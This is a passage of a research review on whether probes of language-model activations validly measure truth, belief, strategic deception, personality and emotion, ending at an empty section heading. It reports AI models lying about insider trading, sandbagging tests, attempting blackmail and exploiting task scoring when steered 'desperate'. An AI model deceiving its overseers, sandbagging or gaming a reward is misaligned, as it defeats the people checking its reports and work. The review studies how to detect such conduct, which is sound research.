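"Paris is in France" is true, probable and widely believed, and an honest assistant would say it. A probe trained on such statements could learn any mixture of these properties. Each of the following sentences has some of these properties but not others.

| Sentence | True | Probable in context | Widely believed | Suits a role | Meant to mislead |
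|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is not in France." | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The Sun goes round the Earth", from a model told to play an ancient astronomer | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "I studied the company's public accounts", from a trading agent that did study them but bought shares because of a secret tip | Yes | Yes | – | Perhaps | Apparently |

The first sentence is probable because of its opening words. Marks and Tegmark (2023) note in *The Geometry of Truth* that after "The city of Paris is not in", the language model LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The third sentence is misleading but not false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive in this way. Such deception contains no false statements for a detector to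 find.

### Early truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built one of the first truth probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Most of the false statements gave one subject a property of another, such as giving hydrogen another element's atomic number. They trained the probe on activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71 per cent for one language model and 83 per cent for another. The same kind of classifier reached only 54 per cent with BERT's representations of the sentences, so superficial features of the wording probably do not explain the result.

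Despite the paper's title, the model was mostly reading statements the researchers had supplied. Recognising a falsehood is different from recognising a lie, which depends on what the speaker believes.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a larger model and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then added the original versions of the test statements, and negated statements on another topic, to the training data. The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers, in per cent.

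| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have classified only about 18 per cent of the negated scientific facts correctly. The real probes did better than that but worse than guessing, so they must have relied partly on something that negation leaves unchanged.

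Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe trained only on affirmative statements may detect how closely a statement's terms are associated, as well as whether the statement is true. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in "Beijing is in China" and in "Beijing is not in China". Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be 1 if its terms are closely associated and −1 if they are not. In affirmative statements t = a, and in negated ones t = −a. A probe that scores t + a therefore classifies every affirmative statement correctly and gives every negated statement a score of zero. Training on both kinds of statement removes the correlation between a and t, so the probe has to learn t.

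Their own results fit this account. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false city statements was opposite to the one that separated their negated versions. The two directions became roughly perpendicular in later layers and eventually lined up, as they would if the model represented association first and truth later.

### Directions that hold across datasets

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple, unambiguous statements and tested them on statements with different topics and structures. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two sets of statements share no obvious superficial feature.

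They also tested whether the truth probes were only detecting how probable the text was. The truth of a statement correlated with the log probability the model gave it, at 0.85 for city statements and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but at −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative. The truth probes generalised much better, so they were measuring more than probability.

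The evidence from interventions is less clear. Marks and Tegmark had the models label Spanish translations "TRUE" or "FALSE" while shifting their activations along a probe's direction. In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means it made the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse.

| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
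|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The directions learned from cities clearly affect the models' verdicts. But a direction for likely text, learned from data unrelated to truth, did surprisingly well in three of the four mean-difference tests. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this happened because truth and probability are so strongly correlated for Spanish translations. Repeating the experiment on the negated translations would help separate the two, because raising "truth" should still make the model more inclined to answer "TRUE", while raising "probability" should make it less inclined.

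Even success there would leave some rival interpretations open. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "easy to verify".

### Finding someone else's opinion

The probes described so far learned from human labels, which record what people know and not necessarily what the model knows. Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem with contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It turns each question into two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, that give opposite answers. It then trains a probe p to minimise

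[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. In effect, the method looks for a quantity that obeys one of the laws a belief should obey, which is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl wanted.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that one such law is not enough to identify knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the formula zero, so the formula cannot favour knowledge over any other such property.

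Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They took film reviews, which a probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Two other unsupervised methods then learned to detect the added word, as did contrast-consistent search in many of its training runs. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. A supervised probe still classified the reviews well, so the information was present, but the unsupervised methods had picked up a more prominent feature instead.

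In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, Alice disliked capitalism, so she had given wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. She had not yet answered the final question, but almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer she would presumably give.

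Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that a probe that appears to measure Alice's opinion of a review may only detect whether the word for her opinion matches the word in the proposed answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later tried to remove such distracting features by clustering the activations before training the probe. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that extra consistency rules would be enough, because a capable model can represent the beliefs of many people, and each person's beliefs may be consistent.

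### Probes for strategic deception

Later work turned from truth to deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes for it on three small sets of artificial examples, which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe as follows:

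- **Contrasting instructions:** the model reads true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest or to be dishonest.
- **Role-play:** a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the probe predicts which the model did.
- **Self-description:** the probe is the difference in activations between "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?"

In the first set, the facts are true under both instructions, so the label depends only on the instruction. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting a request for dishonesty. The third probe's direction is the reverse of what its wording would suggest, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose it based on their empirical results.

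The probes were tested in situations unlike their training examples. In one, a model acting as a stock trader receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information. No one has told the model to lie. In another, the model is instructed to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. The trading test is more demanding because the probe has to generalise from instructed deception to deception that the model starts itself.

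*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested how well a probe trained on role-play carries over to insider trading and sandbagging in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen principal components of the role-play activations, the probe did nearly as well on those two tasks as a probe trained on them. The role-play examples therefore contain a signal that carries over, but the search for these components used labels from the target tasks. Ranking the components by the probe's own weights did not improve on using all of them.

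### Testing the probes on several kinds of lie

Von Klinski and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill probes and several others on models that had adopted false beliefs as part of a role. They wrote prompts for 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*, and collected 8,916 answers from three language models. For each question, the ordinary assistant gave a true answer and the character gave a false one.

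In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against a specific rival:

- **Probability:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt states that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
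- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]" as answers to 7 + 6.

The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, a probe tends to rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Probability | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, contrasting instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
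| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, self-description | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts and their negations, in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

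The contrasting-instructions probe falls from 0.86 to below chance once the prompt no longer reveals the answer. On the compliance test, nearly all the earlier probes rank a wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest than a right answer in the wrong brackets. The self-description probe is the exception, at 0.96, but it scores in the wrong direction on other tests, so the 0.96 is not evidence of validity. The probe with by far the largest training set did worst on compliance, so more training data did not solve the problem.

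The new probe was trained on simple facts, their negations, and questions where the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. Von Klinski and colleagues say its perfect scores on the compliance and probability tests are unsurprising, because that last group of training examples already separates truth from both. Its score of 0.98 on the characters' answers is better evidence. The researchers do not think the list of rivals is complete, because in another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three specific tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

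Other recent work compares different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) used ten datasets and correlated the scores of probes designed for different types of deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared deception that a model was told to commit with deception it began without instruction, and distinguished fabrication from omission. It found that a method can succeed at either detecting or controlling deception and fail at the other, as in the steering experiments on sentiment and grammar.

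*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes on one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies, and tested them on three other kinds of lie. Only one of the paper's four language models had data for all three kinds, so comparing average scores across the models would mix differences between the models with differences between the kinds of lie.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) used much broader training data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. Some design choices remove specific shortcuts. For example, families built from a model's own deception games also include replies that the model did not write, so a probe cannot use authorship as a clue. The paper reports that its probes detect sabotage and catch deception that a model does not put into words. Still, 76 per cent of the transcripts came from existing datasets with follow-up questions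 added, and only 5.5 per cent contained any reasoning.

### Disagreement over what counts as deception

Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even when the model is playing a character who believes it. They reason that a falsehood can harm a user whatever produced it. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) instead labelled sarcasm, games of "wrong answers only", recited lines, translations, and the speech of characters such as a medieval peasant as honest, because the model was not trying to mislead anyone. It tested the Goldowsky-Dill probes on these cases and found that the probes often raised false alarms.

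A probe therefore scores higher on the first test if it flags a medieval physician's errors, and lower on the second if it flags a medieval peasant's. Both labels are defensible, but they belong to different constructs, like the two readings of aggressiveness that Cronbach and Meehl described.

Smith and colleagues argue that even if researchers agree to define deception as strategic deception, they cannot label an example with certainty without knowing what the model believes and intends. They think researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence, and they describe three ways an apparent example can turn out to be something else.

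A model's deception may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without thinking about what predators believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change what the listener knows. In the trading scenario, for instance, the experimenter could tell the agent that its manager has already read the tip. Denial would then gain the agent nothing, so the agent should stop denying if it aims to keep its manager ignorant, but continue if the denial is a reflex.

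A model that answers falsely in a deception test may be role-playing. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie under pressure. One of its prompts casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but also described its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who had probably written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. If the model was playing a part for a reader it expected to recognize the fiction, its false answer was not deception.

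Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini usually kept this identity even when they told it to stop role-playing, although the same request made it drop its MASK characters almost every time. The prompt may therefore have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If a model believes it is Qwen, it is mistaken rather than lying when it says so, and a lie detector should not flag the statement.

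A fourth case shows how a label that looks correct can be wrong for one model. In an earlier version of a Liars' Bench task, the user asked a question about viruses and claimed to need the answer for a biological weapon. A wrong letter from a model that normally knows the answer would count as deception. But Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have been refusing while still following an instruction to reply with one letter.

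### Attempts to get better labels

One response is to stop trying to detect intent and instead detect known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. Smith and colleagues agree that these are easier to produce, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believes. MASK does this by asking the model several related questions in a neutral setting and checking that its answers agree. Larger models give consistent answers more often. This check improves reliability, but it does not show that the model still holds the belief in the scenario where it appears to lie, and the Qwen example suggests that it sometimes does not.

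Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clearer, since the reasoning may include an explicit plan to deceive. They also introduce a confounder. If every labelled case of deception includes such a plan, a probe can succeed by detecting text about deception, and its accuracy on these cases doesn't show whether it would detect deception without a written plan.

Another option is to train models to lie about something they demonstrably believe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, judged that most existing models of this kind do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They built 13 that do, using written reasoning as part of the evidence of belief, and tested four lie detectors on them. When a prompt asked for lies, the detectors worked better on more capable language models. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when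 the lying came from training. This is strong evidence that success on instructed lies does not prove that a probe measures lying in general.

### Standards for ascribing belief

All of these labels depend on some way of establishing belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling something inside a language model a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

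**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Otherwise, the model's success would have little to do with its supposed beliefs. But a test needs questions with settled answers, and on those it can't distinguish "true" from "accepted by scientists" or "easy to verify online". Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest adding unanswerable questions, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, to see whether the reading is suitably uncertain. A probe with more than two classes might handle such cases better than one that must choose between "true" and "false". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) develops such a probe.

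**Coherence** requires that the readings reverse when a sentence is negated, stay the same when it is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The Azaria and Mitchell probes failed this requirement. The limited form of coherence used in contrast-consistent search is not sufficient, because many other properties of a sentence also meet it.

**Uniformity** means that the same method for reading a model's beliefs works across subjects. The requirement is partly practical, because a method that works only for cities cannot reveal what a model believes about medicine. The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words is evidence for uniformity, while the different directions for statements and their negations are evidence against it. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better methods might find a uniform pattern even where no single linear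 direction works across subjects.

**Use** means that the model relies on the representation as it would rely on a belief. Suppose an experimenter shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. A model asked what to take out in the rain should then become less likely to recommend an umbrella. This goes further than the experiment by Marks and Tegmark, which changed a "TRUE" or "FALSE" verdict, because the belief has to affect a different decision. Use is also hard to test in general, since a deceptive model would need accurate beliefs as much as an honest one, but would act on them differently.

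In the terms of construct validity, accuracy is agreement with a criterion, coherence supplies the laws that belief should obey, and the fourth requirement is the use claim. The requirements are less helpful for distinguishing a model's own beliefs from those of a character it is playing. A well-informed character's beliefs may also be accurate, coherent and uniform, and a model playing that character would use them. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues faces a related difficulty. They removed every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so "true" and "what the assistant believes" are the same label in the remaining data. Questions on which the assistant is consistently mistaken would separate the two, and a belief probe should then match the assistant's answer rather than the correct one.

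Even a valid measure of a model's beliefs would not show whether it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that any two of belief, desire and action help to infer the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both beliefs and desires are uncertain, and in plain conversation its only actions are the words whose honesty is in question. A second method, such as asking the model about itself, has the same weakness if the model is keeping up a lie.

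Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying agents that act as well as talk. If a trading agent buys shares on a tip and then denies having had one, the purchase is evidence of what it believed, independent of what it says. However, the purchase does not show whether the agent thought its manager was a real person to deceive or a character in a story.

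## Personality and emotion in language models

A researcher who doubts a "truth" probe can at least test it on statements with known answers. No such facts exist for a probe called "agreeableness" or "happiness", so agreement between different methods has to carry most of the weight. Researchers currently use five:

- **Questionnaires:** the model rates how well general statements describe it, usually from 1 to 5.
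- **Numeric self-reports:** the model rates its current state during a conversation, for example how happy it is from 0 to 9.
- **Directions in activations:** a probe scores the trait or emotion.
- **Judged behaviour:** people or other language models read the model's responses and rate them.
- **Steering:** the researcher steers the model along such a direction and checks whether the answers or the judged behaviour change.

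These methods are only partly independent. Questionnaires and self-reports both rely on what a model writes about itself, and a steering test usually combines a probe's direction with a judge's ratings.

### Persona vectors and shared wording

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues extracted directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up (hallucinate). They had the model respond under two contrasting system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and took the difference between its average activations under each as the persona vector. They used these vectors to monitor and control changes in a model's character during deployment and further training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extended the approach to 53 traits, including the "Big Five" of human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion,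 agreeableness and neuroticism.

Researchers commonly validate a vector for a personality trait by steering a model with it and having another language model score the result. In *PERSONA* (2026), scores from the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rose steadily with the strength of steering. Vectors for opposite traits also pointed in roughly opposite directions, as expected.

However, a vector and a judge can agree because both are based on the same wording. Suppose a researcher describes warmth as "friendly, encouraging phrasing". A model instructed to be warm writes "Great question!", and the vector captures that style. Steering with the vector produces more such phrases, and a judge given the same description scores them highly. This could happen even if the vector had nothing to do with how the model treats a user in distress. The agreement would be method variance, like the agreement between verbal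 tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Let T be the trait and W the use of stock phrases, and suppose that they are independent. If the vector's score and the judge's score each equal 0.4T + 0.6W plus independent noise, and all the variables have a variance of 1, then the two scores correlate at

0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52.

That would look like respectable convergent validity, but 0.36 of it comes from the phrases.

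Several published validations are open to this objection. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had language models write personas from questionnaire scores, then gave each persona the same questionnaire. The new scores were close to the originals, but the descriptions closely mirrored some of the questionnaire's items, so the study also gave some personas a second questionnaire. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that persona-vector scores rose with the level of a trait in a system prompt, but a language model had written the prompts.

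Checking the judge against people helps only if the check includes difficult cases. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people judged which response in each of 30 pairs was more evil. One agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 28 pairs and the other on 29. But the model had scored one response in every pair below 20 and the other above 70, so the two were probably easy to tell apart. Stock phrases can also sway human readers. Behaviour that can be counted without using the language of the trait would be stronger evidence.

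### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes their method and repeats the central part of it. They used 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token (a word or part of a word) onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is

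v(e) = average for stories about e − average for all stories.

They then removed the main directions in which emotionally neutral dialogues vary, so that the vectors would depend less on general features of the text.

Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how excited or calm). The two main directions of variation among the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal at 0.81 and 0.66, respectively. Hollowell generated new stories with Claude, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, a base model that has not been trained to act as an assistant, and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. The arousal correlation held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

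The vectors do more than detect the names of emotions, since the stories were not supposed to use those names and none of the 300 that Hollowell checked did. But Claude wrote all the stories, so the vectors may partly reflect how Claude writes a sad scene. Some of the structure also comes from the meanings of individual words. In Gemma's fixed word vectors, before any context is processed, the correlation with valence was already 0.48, though the correlation with arousal was only 0.18.

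It is also unclear whose emotion a vector measures. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) point out in *Don't Ask* that Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion probes track the emotions of any character in a text. "A character here is sad" would then be a better label than "the model is sad".

Shared wording cannot easily explain the results of steering experiments. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues' "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to attempt blackmail and to exploit flaws in how a task was scored, while their "calm" vector made both less likely. Neither behaviour depends on how desperate the text sounds. The "desperate" vector evidently affects what the model does, but a vector for urgency or high stakes might have the same effect.

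In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), steering along valence and arousal directions also changed how often three open models refused requests or flattered users. These changes could be unwanted side effects or the expected result of a change in mood. To use them as discriminant evidence, researchers would have to state in advance which behaviours an emotion should leave unchanged.

### Asking a model to rate its own state

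Martorell and Bianchi tested whether a model's ratings of its own state agree with probes for that state. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For the wellbeing probe, each model answered 20 neutral questions under a system prompt telling it to be sad, and again under one telling it to be happy. The probe's direction v is proportional to

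(average happy activations − average sad activations) / variance,

where the division is done separately for each activation, using its average variance under the two prompts. This stops a few highly variable activations from dominating the probe.

When Martorell and Bianchi steered along the probes, a judge model picked the response steered towards the named state in 63 to 97 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and the state. The probes also gave higher scores to responses written under instructions such as "respond in the happiest way possible" than to those written under the opposite instruction. Shared wording weakens both checks. The sad system prompt asked for "subdued, heavy, reflective wording", and the judge had to say which answer "sounds" happier, so the wellbeing probe may measure tone. They accept that their probes may be closer to expressed emotion than to an inner state,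 but reply that a rating is a poor measure if it fails to track even the emotion expressed in the model's last response.

Each model then held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model acting as the user. After every response, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, then deleted the question and answer so that neither could influence the rest of the conversation. They calculated the rating as Σ i·p(i), where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the digit i.

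The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changed for each standard deviation of the probe's score, averaged over the eight models. The last column uses the probe's score at the start of the model's next ordinary response, with no rating question before it.

| State | Before the question | After the question | Next ordinary response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
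| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The ratings hardly tracked the state the question was supposed to measure. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probes' scores fell. The ratings and probes agreed better after the question, but by then the model was computing its answer, so the probe may have been detecting the rating itself. The question also shifted the probes' scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last response shifted them just as much, so the shift was not specific to questions about emotions.

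Martorell and Bianchi tested whether the models use these directions when choosing a rating by steering along each probe and asking the question again. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The average difference between negative and positive steering was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. In the two smallest Llama models, they also steered along 20 random directions. Only four of the eight probe effects were larger than every random one, which weakens the evidence that the models use the probe directions.

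The ratings did worse on discriminant validity. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and chance would produce 8. In Llama 8B, for example, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A more sensitive test did find that ratings were associated slightly more strongly with their own probes.

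Ratings of different states correlated at 0.23 on average, while the probe scores taken at the same moment were almost uncorrelated (0.02). The ratings probably correlate largely because they share a question format. A model's ratings of its own state were also associated with its ratings of the user's state (0.27 to 0.38) nearly as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44).

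Larger models were no better at matching a rating to its own probe. The study used a single wording for each state and did not let the models reason before answering, so other procedures might work better.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Self-reports might fail because words such as "happy" do not describe how language models differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this explanation with a questionnaire about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers and refusing harmless requests. The questionnaire had 240 statements to rate and 60 scenarios with a choice of responses. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

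Contreras used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings varied together, and kept 100 statements in five groups:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request);
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment);
- guardedness (caution and refusals);
- boldness (original and opinionated answers);
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue).

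The scores were highly reliable. For every factor, scores from the first 15 runs had a correlation of at least 0.965 with scores from the last 15.

Contreras then built a multitrait-multimethod matrix from these five scores and the models' scores on a standard Big Five questionnaire. The largest correlation was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none of the 25 correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The matrix differs from Campbell and Fiske's design because both questionnaires use self-report and the same five-point scale, and the five factors are not meant to match the Big Five. It therefore provides little evidence about convergence between methods. It is also weak evidence that the two sets of traits are distinct, because with only 25 models a correlation would need to reach about 0.59 to pass the strictest step of the correction. Contreras treats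 the matrix as purely descriptive.

A clearer test of convergence compared the rated statements with the scenarios, which covered the same 12 topics. Scores from the two formats had an average correlation of −0.07, so the formats ranked the models in unrelated orders.

To compare the self-reports with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on all five factors, and three judge models rated all 2,500. The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The last column gives the correlation between self-report and people's ratings, corrected for noise in both.

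| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

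People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings was only 0.09. Guardedness is the most informative example because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

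Verbosity may be an exception, although the confidence interval for its value of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also did not predict how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The responsiveness scores may show method variance among language models. Self-reports correlated much more strongly with judge models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18), and controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the correlation with the judge models. Training may have shaped both the self-reports and the judge models' ratings around the same notion of how a helpful assistant sounds. A researcher who had validated the questionnaire with judge models alone would have concluded that its responsiveness score worked well. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant (p = 0.042, without correction for multiple tests), so the result needs replication.

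The gap between self-report and behaviour may vary with the situation. Only four of the 20 requests were chosen to elicit guardedness. On those four, self-reported guardedness correlated with people's ratings at 0.35 instead of −0.14, though there were few ratings and the interval includes zero. A larger set of relevant requests could show whether the guardedness score predicts behaviour where caution matters.

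### Comparing models with human correlations

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) tests whether a model's directions for psychological traits and states relate to each other as those traits and states do in people. The test resembles Campbell and Fiske's fourth criterion, which requires a consistent pattern of relations among constructs. The human correlations came from 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which measure 16 traits and states such as empathic concern, loneliness and life satisfaction. If lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life, the model's directions for loneliness and life satisfaction should point away from each other.

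To find a direction, Hsu and colleagues gave a model a complete set of questionnaire answers and asked it to respond as that person would to 20 open-ended questions, such as how they spend a weekend. They set every answer about loneliness, for example, to its maximum in one condition and its minimum in the other, and randomized the remaining answers. The direction is the difference between the two conditions' averages, as for a persona vector. They then correlated the 120 cosine similarities between pairs of directions with the 120 human correlations.

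The match was 0.66 for Qwen 14B Instruct, 0.42 for Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.37 for Llama 8B Instruct. It was close to zero for the smaller models, and at most 0.14 for any base model. Yet the base version of Qwen 14B could reproduce human correlations in its answers. When given a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked to predict their answers to the others, it even exaggerated the relations between traits. A model can therefore give human-like answers without having matching directions.

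Similar wording could explain a match if, for instance, the loneliness and life satisfaction questions used related words. Hsu and colleagues measured the similarity of the questions' texts in two ways, using each model's own word vectors and a separate text-embedding model. Holding similarity constant lowered the average match across all 14 models from 0.115 to 0.113 with one measure and 0.110 with the other. This small drop is weak evidence, because most of the models had almost no match to begin with. But no model's match fell by as much as 0.03, so most of the 0.66 match for Qwen 14B Instruct remained. A match could still reflect common beliefs about people that a model has learned, such as that lonely people are dissatisfied.

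Hsu and colleagues also compared the effects of steering with the human correlations, as an exploratory test. They fitted a new direction for each trait by predicting the students' scores from the activations. They then added each direction in turn and measured how much the model's answers on all 16 traits changed. Some directions may shift every answer, and some answers may be easy to shift, so they adjusted each effect M(i, j) of direction i on trait j:

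adjusted M(i, j) = M(i, j) − average of row i − average of column j + overall average.

In one run with Llama 8B Instruct, the adjusted effects correlated with the human matrix at 0.28 (p = 0.009). In a second run, which used the original kind of direction for the nine traits whose directions were reliable enough, the correlation was 0.14 and not significant. Qwen 3B Instruct produced some of the strongest steering results, but its directions barely matched the human pattern (0.03). The steering and direction tests therefore give different results about which models have human-like structure, although they mostly used different kinds of direction. The wording control did not cover steering, so similarly worded questions could still account for some of the 0.28.

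*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared how traits are arranged in people and in a single model, and likewise cautions that a match does not show that the model uses the structure. Hsu and colleagues showed through steering that their directions can change answers, but not that the model relies on them when it predicts a student's answers.

### Do human trait categories fit?

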